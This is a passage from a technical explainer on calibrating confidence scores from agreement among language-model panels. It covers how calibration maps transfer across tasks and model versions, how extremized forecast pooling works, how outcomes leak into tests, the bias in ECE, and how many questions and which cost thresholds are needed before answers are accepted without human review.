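The difference in accuracy between two tasks poorly predicted which transfers would fail. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. When a different model wrote the answers for the judges, the correlation fell to 0.09.

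Changing how text is presented can also cause drift within a subject. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested a map for a model's own confidence scores on the same texts converted to capital letters. The model's accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and its raw calibration error rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The old map reduced the error to 0.169, while a map fitted on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116.

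#### Predicting agreement from one answer

Some systems save computation by estimating agreement instead of measuring it, and the estimate can also drift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* describes a method that learns from pairs of sampled answers to predict whether a second answer would match the first. Training requires no answer key, and the trained method needs only one answer per question. The paper tests it with nine reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters.

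On mathematics, its ECE was 0.046 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. It rose to 0.095 when one set was GSM8K and the other was PolyMath, which has problems in several languages. On trivia and science questions, changing datasets raised the ECE from 0.119 to 0.157. Moving between groups of languages within PolyMath, such as from Romance languages to the others, gave an ECE of 0.076. On the mathematics transfers, a simpler version that only remapped token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities, with an ECE of 0.140 compared with 0.101.

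Measured vote share over 100 samples had an ECE of 0.035 on the same mathematics transfers. It uses no fitted map, so fitting on the wrong dataset could not affect it. But its ECE on trivia and science was 0.141, so it still needed correction there.

### New models and new versions

A map fitted for one model can fail badly on another, even on the same questions. When Ma and colleagues applied Qwen3-4B's isotonic map to Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.624. Transferring a temperature-scaling map instead raised it to 0.824. That matches Llama's 82.4% accuracy on GSM8K, so the temperature-scaling map must have given nearly every answer a confidence close to zero. On GSMHard, the same transfer lowered the ECE from 0.622 to 0.304, but probably only because most of Llama's answers there were wrong.

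Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 have different error rates at high agreement, which suggests that the same vote share does not indicate the same accuracy for every model, even though the scale is the same.

Updates to a single model can change its scores just as much. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared how different versions of the same AI models rated 24 research papers. When the instructions said that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 92% of the papers an accepting score and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 12%. Changes to the instructions and the surrounding software moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. A map fitted to the older version's ratings would almost certainly not have suited the newer version's.

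Newer versions are not always better calibrated either. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested three successive 70-billion-parameter Llama models on 14 comparisons with human survey data. The two older models got the direction of the result right in 13 cases and the newest in 10. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect steady improvement.

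These studies measured ratings and survey predictions, not vote shares. The evidence that model updates change the meaning of agreement comes mostly from research on training.

#### How further training changes agreement

Many model updates involve reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that this training steadily concentrated a model's probabilities and made its outputs more alike. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding whole responses for being correct leads to overconfidence, because the model learns to put nearly all its probability on one response.

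Models can agree more without becoming more accurate. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) trained two small models on medical calculations and gave their reasoning to a group of five models. After the training, the five models agreed with one another more. Their accuracy also rose with reasoning from the Llama model, but stayed flat with reasoning from the DeepSeek model.

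The training stage that reduces output variety differs between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared related models that went through the same three stages with different data. A model trained for long reasoning lost most of its variety before reinforcement learning, which then restored some of it on most tasks. In a model trained to follow instructions, reinforcement learning reduced variety further. So a user who knows only that a model has had more training cannot tell whether g will go up or down.

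Training that uses agreement as the reward is the most serious case. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that this training pushes a model towards whatever answer was most common at the start. If that answer is wrong, the correct one can vanish from the samples. Encouraging exploration can keep it there, but the paper proves that exploration which treats all answers alike cannot overturn a wrong majority. When the samples agree on nearly every question, vote share carries almost no information, and no map can restore it.

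An old map can stop working after a model update even if accuracy stays stable. *Continual Calibration* (2026) studied models that give a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one at a stated rate. It found that repeated fine-tuning could break that rate before accuracy fell. To correct this, it proposes keeping a small labelled set for each task and refitting the confidence thresholds after every update. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) similarly advises rerunning a fixed set of test items whenever the model version or settings change.

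### Comparing the remedies

Afrin and Shihab tested most of the available remedies on the same 448 transfers of judge ratings:

| Method | Labels from the new task | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from one other task | None | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, reweighted towards the new task | None | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, corrected for base accuracy | None | +0.023 | 49% |
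| Temperature scaling from one other task | None | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from seven other tasks combined | None | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling on the new task | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling on the new task | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |

New labels helped Platt scaling much more than temperature scaling. Temperature scaling transferred fairly well without them, probably because it has no intercept like Platt scaling's B and so carries over less of the old task's base accuracy. The difference between 13% and 9% is well within the uncertainty.

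#### A small labelled sample

Sixteen labels were enough here partly because the raw ratings were bad. Their average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Scores that start out closer to calibrated need more labels before a new map improves them. Like Hovsepian and colleagues, Ma and colleagues found that 50 labels were often enough, and that harder datasets needed fewer, because a small random sample from an easy dataset contains few mistakes.

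With so few labels, it can be better to estimate only the base accuracy and keep the old ratios. Suppose the panel is right on 25 of 50 new questions. The corrected confidence in a unanimous answer is then 0.64, with a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.76. Measuring accuracy directly on the 22 or so unanimous answers expected in the sample gives a wider interval, about 0.44 to 0.84. The narrower interval is valid only if the old ratio still holds, so the direct measurement is a useful check.

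#### Reweighting

Reweighting fits the map again on the old questions, giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. The weights usually come from a classifier trained to tell old questions from new. If the classifier can tell them apart almost perfectly, hardly any of the old questions resemble the new ones, so reweighting is unlikely to help much.

Dey and colleagues found this when the task or subject changed. The classifier's AUROC was above 0.99, and after reweighting, the 500 old questions carried only as much information as 8 to 46 equally weighted ones. When only the difficulty changed, they carried as much as about 200. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, the classifier also separated the tasks almost perfectly. After the researchers capped the largest weights, the rest were nearly equal, so the reweighted map was almost identical to the original. Reweighting therefore suits a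 new mixture of familiar questions but not a new subject.

#### Predicted labels

Dey and colleagues had more success with a model that predicts whether an answer is correct. They trained it on the old labelled questions, using the language model's internal signals, and applied it to 500 new, unlabelled ones. An isotonic map fitted to these predictions had 4.9% to 16.4% less squared error than one fitted to the old labels.

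This works only if the predictor's mistakes cancel out among answers with the same score. In a constructed test, a predictor that was always 0.08 too high produced a map with the same bias, regardless of the number of questions. Using the predictor's output directly gave even lower errors, but that requires access to the language model's internal signals for every answer.

#### Separate maps and partial pooling

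Fitting a separate map for each subject avoids averaging over subjects where agreement means different things. Dey and colleagues tested a version of this in which software grouped the questions and fitted an isotonic map to each group. It beat a single isotonic map in four of six cases, but it used only old labels and still made Qwen's scores worse when moved from GSM8K to MATH. Separate maps also leave less data for fitting each one. If the 500 questions in the invented example came equally from five subjects, each subject would have only about ten two-vote answers.

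Partial pooling is a compromise that starts from the accuracy in other subjects and moves towards the new subject's own results as labels accumulate:

p = (k + m·p₀) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of labelled answers at one agreement level in the new subject, k is how many of them are right, and p₀ is the average accuracy at that level in other subjects. The number m sets the weight given to p₀, measured in labelled answers. Setting m = 2 and p₀ = 1/2 gives the smoothing formula for a table of observed accuracy.

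The right m depends on how much subjects differ. If their accuracies at this level have a standard deviation of τ, then m = p₀(1 − p₀)/τ² − 1. In Liu's data, the accuracy of unanimous answers ranged from 0.70 to 0.995 across the five larger benchmarks, with a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. This gives an m of about 5, so the other benchmarks together count for only as much as about five labelled unanimous answers from a new one. If 6 of 10 such answers are right, the pooled confidence is (6 + 4.4)/15 = 0.69. If 60 of 100 are right, it is 0.61.

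Subjects within one application are probably more alike than these benchmarks, which would justify a larger m. None of the transfer studies above tested partial pooling. Afrin and Shihab came closest by fitting temperature scaling to seven tasks combined, but that method cannot adjust to the new task as labels arrive.

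## Fitting the map on forecasts that resolve later

For a question about a future event, each model usually gives a probability, which can't be scored until the event happens or its deadline passes. Suppose five models put the chance that a law will pass this year at 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.74. Counted as votes, all five are "yes", so g = 1, the same as if all five forecasts were 0.99.

The two parts of agreement among probabilities are the centre, which is the value the forecasts lie around, and the spread, which is how far apart they are. Forecasts of 0.40, 0.60, 0.72, 0.83 and 0.90 have about the same centre as the first five, measured in log odds, but a much wider spread.

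### Pooling the forecasts

The standard map averages the log odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and then rescales the result:

logit(p*) = a + b · mean logit(pᵢ)

For the first five forecasts, the log odds are 0.85, 0.94, 1.10, 0.75 and 1.05. Their mean is 0.94, which converts back to a pooled forecast of 0.72. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, the mean becomes 1.41 and the probability rises to 0.80. Setting b above 1 is called extremizing, because it moves forecasts towards 0 or 1.

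The map is Platt scaling applied to the mean log odds, so software can fit a and b on resolved forecasts in the same way. Satopää, Baron and colleagues used a method of this kind in 2014. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) describes it as a logistic regression that extremizes the average log odds. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* notes that extremizing worked well on geopolitical questions, but objects that b is one more number for researchers to tune.

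The intercept *a* corrects a general lean towards "yes" or "no". Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On average, their probabilities for "yes" were 7 to 14 percentage points too high. A negative value of *a* would reduce them.

The intercept also sets the point from which forecasts move. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* explains that extremizing should move a forecast away from the prior probability, which need not be 0.5. In one set of 113 Metaculus questions, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), only 22% of the events happened. On such questions, a pooled forecast of 0.30 is above the base rate, so it is evidence in favour of the event. With b = 1.5, extremizing away from 0.5 would lower this forecast to 0.22, while extremizing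 away from the base rate would raise it to 0.35.

Averaging log odds requires care with extreme and missing forecasts. A single forecast of exactly 1 makes the mean infinite, so Murphy's system limits submitted forecasts to between 0.02 and 0.98. It also counts a failed run as 0.5. If four runs give 0.95 and one fails, the pooled forecast drops to 0.91, although the failure is not evidence about the event. Leaving out the failed run would keep the pooled forecast at 0.95.

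### Why different information justifies extremizing

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons for extremizing in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. The first is that random errors pull an average of probabilities towards 0.5, because probabilities cannot go above 1 or below 0. If two forecasters should both say 0.95 but err by roughly equal amounts in log odds and say 0.99 and 0.81, the average is 0.90. Averaging log odds largely avoids this problem.

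The second reason is that forecasters may know different things. If five people each have a separate piece of evidence that makes an event somewhat likely, someone who knew all five would be much more confident than any one of those people. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar showed that the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

A simple model gives a formula for b. Suppose the event has an even chance in advance, each of k forecasters is calibrated on their own evidence, and the evidence is normally distributed with the same variance whether or not the event happens. If any two forecasters' evidence has a correlation of ρ once the outcome is fixed, the correct slope is

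b = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the formula for effective votes, now applied to evidence instead of errors. For the five forecasts in the example, it gives:

| Correlation of evidence ρ | Correct b | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 5 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 (identical) | 1 | 0.72 |

The same five forecasts can therefore justify anything from 0.72 to 0.99. A slope of 1.5 is right if the correlation is about 0.58.

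Language models that were trained on much of the same text and read the same search results are likely to be near the bottom of the table. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models' probabilities for a home win, draw or away win in 104 football matches and found an average correlation of 0.943 between pairs of models. Averaging the seven models' forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 compared with the average individual model, which scored above 0.5 on the three-outcome scale.

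That small gain follows directly from the small spread. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, cite an identity for a plain average of probabilities p̄ and an outcome y:

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term measures the spread of the forecasts, so averaging nearly identical forecasts can improve only slightly on a typical one. In the example with five close forecasts, the gain is 0.0007 whether or not the law passes.

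Aitchison and colleagues tried every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, but its forecasts were less like the others'. Excluding it lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions and gave no confidence intervals, so the order of the models matters more than the exact figures.

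Spiro's average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors is weaker evidence of overlap than it looks. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is negative whenever the event happens and positive whenever it does not, so errors are correlated even when forecasters have unrelated evidence. Suppose two calibrated forecasters each say either 0.7 or 0.3, and half of the events happen. If their evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed, their errors still have a correlation of 0.84. Measuring shared information requires comparing forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not.

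### Slopes for language-model forecasts

Calibrated forecasters with the same information need no extremizing, but language models may still need it if they are too cautious. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes models giving about 0.6 when the evidence supports 0.85, and suggests that training on human preferences causes this hedging. Its system runs several agents that search the news separately. The paper tests corrections to the average of ten forecasts on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data series. The table gives the Brier scores.

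| Correction | Fixed slope of √3 | Fitted on ForecastBench | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

The score was 0.1140 without correction. Platt scaling fitted on another benchmark gave only about half the improvement of fitting on ForecastBench itself. The best slope for the full system on these questions was 2.27, but the researchers used √3, about 1.73, to avoid overfitting.

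The value √3 comes from Neyman and Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), which analyzes a rule that averages forecasts and then multiplies the average's distance from the prior by a constant factor. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), explains that the rule's guarantee holds when the forecasters' information is substitutable, meaning that each piece adds less when more of the others are known. Alur and colleagues multiplied the log odds instead, so the guarantee does not apply to their method.

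The gain also did not carry over to a later forecaster, the GPT-5.1 system in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, which Alur co-wrote. The same slope slightly worsened that system's scores. Averaging ten of its runs without extremizing improved its Brier score by 6.6%.

Murphy fitted a more flexible map, with one slope for all questions and a separate intercept for each source, such as a prediction market or a set of economic statistics. A penalty kept the intercepts close together, much like partial pooling. The map did not improve forecasts by Gemini 3.1 Pro by a statistically clear margin. Even this result may overstate the map's benefit, because the fitting data could include the same question at another date.

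A fitted b above 1 can therefore mean that the models draw on different information, that each model is underconfident, or both. Fitting a slope to single forecasts helps separate these causes. If single forecasts already need a slope of 1.5, underconfidence may explain most of the correction, and pooling accounts only for any further increase. The slope can also fall below 1 when models are overconfident. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls this correction anti-extremizing and examines when it is appropriate.

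### Whether the spread adds anything

The right response to wide disagreement depends on its cause. A wide spread caused by random errors is a reason to move the pooled forecast towards the prior, but if the models differ because they have found different evidence, combining their forecasts may justify more confidence. In the simple model above, the spread adds no information once the mean log odds are known.

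Spread can also appear useful only because it is related to the pooled forecast. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5. Models' forecasts can also differ more around 0.5 than near 0 or 1. Spread will then correlate with error even if it adds no information, so a fair test must compare questions with similar pooled forecasts.

Murphy tested a rule that reduces the slope when separate runs of one model disagree:

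logit(p*) = α · mean logit(pᵢ), where α = max(f, 1 − c·s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the log odds, c sets how much disagreement lowers the slope, and f is the lowest slope allowed. With invented values of c = 0.3 and f = 0.5, the five close forecasts would give 0.71 and the widely spread ones 0.66. But when Murphy chose c and f by cross-validation on 400 ForecastBench questions, the best setting was α = 1, which ignores the spread.

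Spread also depends on how a system works. When Murphy's system kept a running summary of its evidence, the average standard deviation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs on market questions fell from 0.094 to 0.030. Under a rule fitted before that change, the lower spread would have wrongly counted as greater certainty about the events.

Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, found that disagreement predicted error in financial forecasts, but probably only because some assets are harder to forecast. The study covered 928 forecasts of returns on shares and other assets over about three months, each averaged from the answers of Gemini models given seven different sets of instructions. The average error was 10.3 percentage points in the 25% of forecasts with the least disagreement and 21.1 in the 25% with the most. But predicting no price change for the same assets gave errors of 9.9 and 21.2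 points.

Past price volatility explained much of the pattern. After Ramdowar adjusted for volatility, recent price movement and the size of the forecast, disagreement had no clear relation to error. This is weak evidence about skilled panels. These forecasts had almost no correlation with the actual returns (0.03), so disagreement could hardly have indicated where the models' judgement was better.

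Before adding spread to a map, a user should therefore check that it improves predictions on later questions compared with a map that already uses the centre and any obvious measure of difficulty. Spread should change the map's slope, as in Murphy's rule, because disagreement alone does not favour "yes" or "no".

### Problems with resolved forecasts

#### Leaked answers

Testing models on past events is fast, but the models may already know the outcomes. As with memorised benchmark questions, this makes confident forecasts look too reliable, so the fitted b is usually too high. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that telling models to ignore information from after a certain date did not remove their advantage. It recommends testing a model only on events that happened after its training data ends.

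Removing forecasts that look suspiciously accurate can create the opposite bias. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models had given the correct outcome a probability above 0.95. If all three were equally confident and wrong, the question stayed in. A map fitted on the remaining questions would therefore associate extreme agreement with error. A fair filter has to use the date of the event or direct evidence of a leak, not whether the forecast was right.

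Web searches can reveal an outcome even if the model's training ended before it occurred. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's filter for pages from before a given date in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 41% of the questions, at least one page still directly revealed the answer. The published version also found date filters unreliable on a second major search engine.

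Stricter systems leak less but still need checking. Murphy combined date filters, blocked websites and a language model that screened the results. A second model flagged 1.5% of the remaining results, but those results affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. Alur and colleagues estimated a similar rate of 1.65%. When the team removed every forecast their own checker flagged, the Brier score barely changed, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This suggests that the leaks had little effect on average accuracy, although Alur and colleagues did not report whether the best slope changed.

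#### Questions that resolve early

The first questions to resolve are often unrepresentative of the full set. Suppose 100 questions ask whether different events will happen within a year, each event has a 30% chance, and the events that do happen are spread evenly over the year. After three months, seven or eight will have happened, and every resolved question will have the answer "yes". A map fitted to those questions would raise almost every forecast towards 1.

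The solution is to select questions by deadline, regardless of outcome. Once a deadline has passed, the resolved set should include every question with that deadline, even those that resolved early. Waiting for deadlines to pass can take a long time. ForecastBench releases about 250 market questions per round, and only about 100 from each of the two autumn 2025 rounds that Murphy used had resolved by April 2026.

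Alur and colleagues faced the same delay in a live test. They collected questions from open prediction markets over one week in August 2025, but only 64 markets had closed by 26 August. They compared 1,750 forecasts on open markets with market prices rather than outcomes. Prices give faster feedback, but a map fitted to them would match the market, including its mistakes.

#### Outcomes that move together

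Forecasts about related events provide less evidence than the same number of forecasts about unrelated events. One of Alur and colleagues' test sets has 1,610 questions, but they come from 322 markets, each forecast on five dates. Different events can also share a cause, as when one interest-rate decision affects many share prices.

The formula for effective votes gives a rough idea of the loss. If 200 forecasts fall into ten groups of 20, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they are worth about 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 42 independent ones. Suppose the pooled forecasts are all 0.3 in five groups and all 0.7 in the other five. If they are already calibrated, the standard error of b is about 0.40, compared with 0.18 for 200 independent forecasts. With an error of 0.40, the data could not reliably distinguish a slope of 1 from one of 1.5.

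The rule that all runs of a question stay in the same part of the data therefore also applies to all forecasts on the same event and, ideally, on closely related events. Fitting on earlier periods and testing on later ones also helps, but periods can overlap, as did the only four periods that produced Ramdowar's 928 outcomes. Resampling whole assets accounted for repeated forecasts of the same asset, but it could not show how the results would change in a different market.

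#### Models replaced before their forecasts resolve

Forecasts can take so long to resolve that the models that made them are no longer in use. When the last of Ramdowar's four batches was issued, only one of the 696 outcomes from the earlier three was known, and the model versions had changed between the second batch and the third. Nobody could have fitted a useful map on those earlier batches in time for the last one.

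Running a new model on the old questions would produce enough resolved forecasts immediately, but its training data may include the outcomes. New questions avoid that problem but take time to resolve. One compromise is to start with the old map and test it on new questions with short deadlines. If the old slope fails that test, setting b to 1 until more forecasts resolve is safer than extremizing based on a model that is no longer in the panel.

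## Checking the scores and choosing when to rely on them

A calibration map is ready for use only after its probabilities have matched the results on resolved questions that were not used to fit it. The test must also be large enough to support the claims its user wants to make. The confidence needed to accept an answer without review depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much time or money a review would take.

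### Testing the map on new questions

Suppose the panel from the 500-question example answers 500 new resolved questions, and the smoothed table supplies the confidence. The invented results are:

| Models that agree | Confidence from the map | Correct / questions | Observed accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.897 | 228/250 | 0.912 | 0.87–0.94 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.848 | 99/120 | 0.825 | 0.75–0.88 |
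| 3 of 5 | 0.744 | 52/80 | 0.650 | 0.54–0.75 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.596 | 32/50 | 0.640 | 0.50–0.76 |

A reliability diagram plots each row as a point, with its interval as a vertical bar. All four confidences lie inside their intervals, although the one for three votes is barely inside. Even a perfect map with four levels would have at least one confidence outside its interval almost a fifth of the time, so one miss would not prove that the map had failed.

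The next table compares the map with raw agreement and with a constant score of 0.836, the average accuracy on the original questions.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | Log loss per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 0.032 | 0.136 | 0.434 | 0.69 |
| 0.836 for every answer | 0.014 | 0.147 | 0.469 | 0.50 |
| Raw agreement | 0.082 | 0.144 | infinite | 0.69 |

The constant score has the lowest ECE but is the same for good and bad answers, so any threshold accepts every answer or none. The map has the best Brier score and log loss. Raw agreement has an infinite log loss because it assigns a probability of 1 to 22 wrong answers.

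*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which usually gives a smaller standard error than treating their results as separate samples. The same applies to comparing two confidence scores. Here the map's Brier score is about 0.010 lower than the constant's, with a standard error of 0.004. With only 100 questions, the standard error would be about 0.009, too large to distinguish the map from the constant.

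#### Why a perfect map has a positive ECE

ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations in either direction raise it. Kumar and colleagues point out that the usual estimate is therefore above zero on any finite sample, even when the true error in every bin is zero. On the 500 new questions, a perfect map would have an average ECE of about 0.026, so 0.032 is no cause for concern. On 100 questions, a perfect map's average would be 0.057.

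More bins make this bias worse because each contains fewer answers. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and found that its ECE was consistently large when computed with 15 bins and 200 examples. The bias also affected which calibration method looked best. For ten real classifiers, selecting a method by ordinary ECE gave the same result as using their most careful estimate only three times, while a version of ECE that sets its bins automatically did so seven times.

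Too few bins can hide real errors, so the best number of bins grows with the sample size, but slowly. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a best number proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so doubling the bins requires eight times as many questions. In a synthetic test in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), changing the number of equal-width bins between 5 and 50 moved the ECE by up to 0.02. A panel of five models doesn't require this choice because each agreement level is its own bin. For larger panels, it is safer to use bins with equal numbers of answers and an estimate that subtracts the expected bias.

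#### Results by subject

A map can pass the overall test and still be wrong on every subject. In the earlier example, a confidence of 0.90 was wrong for both arithmetic and chemistry. The test should therefore report results for each subject separately, even if the intervals are wide.

Temperature scaling can improve a judge's probabilities on one task and worsen them on another. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested it on JEV, a low-cost AI judge that gives a probability with each verdict, fitting the scaling on small samples from three tasks. On new items, the log loss (lower is better) fell from 0.496 to 0.304 for checking facts but rose from 0.192 to 0.216 for comparing chatbot answers and from 0.449 to 0.475 for a harder set of comparisons.

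#### A simple rule as a baseline

Accuracy can look impressive when one answer is usually right. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Flash which of two versions of a web page had won a real test with customers. Among the tests held back for confirmation, the model's answers were unanimous in 33 cases and right in 75.8% of those cases. Always choosing the new version would have been right in 93.9% of them.

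Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lopsided answers, was 0.349 for unanimous calls during development and −0.100 on the held-back tests. Dooskin, whose company sells the product, considers the second result inconclusive because 33 calls are too few. That result still does not support the development figure.

### How many questions a strong claim needs

A panel that has made no unanimous mistakes so far may still make them. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives the 95% upper limit:

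e ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. For a panel, n is the number of unanimous answers, not the number of questions. Each error raises the requirement:

| Claim about unanimous answers | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 99% right | 300 | 474 | 630 |
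| At least 99.9% right | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |

The invented panel is unanimous on 52% of questions, so it would need about 575 questions to produce 300 unanimous answers. A panel that agreed unanimously as rarely as Liu's did on GPQA would need about 2,300 questions.

A panel that meets the standard can easily fail a test of the minimum size. If 99.5% of its unanimous answers are correct, a sample of 300 will contain no errors only 22% of the time. The test needs about 2,000 unanimous answers to have an 80% chance of showing that accuracy is above 99%.

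Liu's result on MATH-500 falls just short of supporting the claim of 99% accuracy, because about two errors in 425 unanimous answers give an upper limit of 1.5% on the error rate. Another passage in the paper reports no unanimous errors on 530 mathematics problems, which conflicts with the main results. If there were none among the 425, the limit would be 0.7% and the data would support the claim.

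#### Related questions

These numbers assume independent questions. If the questions come in groups of m whose errors have correlation ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same factor as in the formula for effective votes. *GYROval* (2026) credits this factor, the design effect, to the statistician Leslie Kish. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the requirement rises from 300 unanimous answers to 900.

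Miller measured how much grouping widened the standard error of average accuracy for Anthropic models. Squaring the ratio gives the corresponding increase in sample size:

| Test | What the groups share | Standard error multiplied by | Sample size multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A reading passage | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | One problem in several languages | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | A reading passage | 1.10 | 1.2 |

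The factor for unanimous errors could be different, and it cannot be estimated from a sample without errors. A cautious user can count groups instead of questions, in which case a claim of 99% needs 300 unrelated groups. When the sample contains some errors, about 50 groups is a common minimum for a trustworthy standard error.

#### Rare inputs that cause most failures

Errors can also cluster on particular details of a question. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, changed the names and numbers in grade-school problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In three of the cases they examined, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. For instance, gpt-oss-20b failed repeatedly on one problem when the fraction in it was 2/7. Taking a majority vote over more samples made the failures more concentrated, because it removed the random mistakes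 and left the consistent ones.

A random sample still estimates the average error rate correctly for the same mix of questions, but the rate could rise sharply if users start asking about 2/7 more often. Kim and colleagues used a search that learns which inputs cause failures and samples them more often, then weights the results to recover the overall rate. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling for the same precision.

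### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Whether to accept an answer or send it to a person depends on the cost of each. Let q be the probability that the answer is right, L the loss from a wrong answer, c the cost of a review and r the chance that the answer is still wrong after review. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, while reviewing it costs c + rL. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the resulting rule, which is to review when

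q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, a review costs $10 and 3% of reviewed answers are still wrong. Each review then costs $13 on average, including the cost of the remaining errors, so the confidence threshold for skipping review is 1 − 0.03 − 0.10 = 0.87. The table shows the results of different policies on the original 500 invented questions.

| Answers accepted without review | Wrong answers accepted | Answers reviewed | Expected cost |
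|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 0 | $8,200 |
| Three or more votes | 62 | 50 | $6,850 |
| Four or more votes | 42 | 130 | $5,890 |
| Unanimous only | 26 | 240 | $5,720 |
| None | 0 | 500 | $6,500 |

Accepting only unanimous answers costs the least, as expected from the rule, because their accuracy of 0.90 is above the threshold and the accuracy of four-vote answers is below it. If a wrong answer cost $500, the threshold would rise to 0.95 and every answer would need review. Someone who treated raw agreement as a probability would still accept all the unanimous answers, because their agreement of 1 is above any threshold.

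Splitting the results by subject saves more. Unanimous chemistry answers are right only 80% of the time, so all 100 should go to review. This lowers the expected cost by another $700, to $5,020.

The rule assumes that reviewers do equally well on every answer. If so, reviewing answers with confidence above 0.97 would do harm, even if it were free, because reviewers would introduce more errors than they removed. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that when reviewers cannot check every answer below the threshold, they should also consider how much harm an error would do, what the check would cost and whether it could fix the problem.

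#### Uncertainty about the threshold

The 95% interval for the unanimous answers in the invented example, 0.86 to 0.93, includes the threshold of 0.87, so we can't quite tell from the data whether to accept them. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk from choosing a threshold on a finite sample separately from calibration.

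Li and colleagues measured this risk in a system that accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold from estimated accuracy gave a 45% risk of losing more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with using GPT-6 alone. Choosing it from a lower confidence bound cut the risk to about 5%. A more cautious threshold sends more answers to review, which costs more. In the invented example, reviewing everything would cost $780 more than accepting the unanimous answers.

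In a fair test, evaluators choose the threshold before seeing the test results, because trying several and reporting the best one makes accuracy look too high. Dooskin also recommends reapplying the threshold to each resample when calculating a confidence interval, because the number of accepted answers also varies between resamples.

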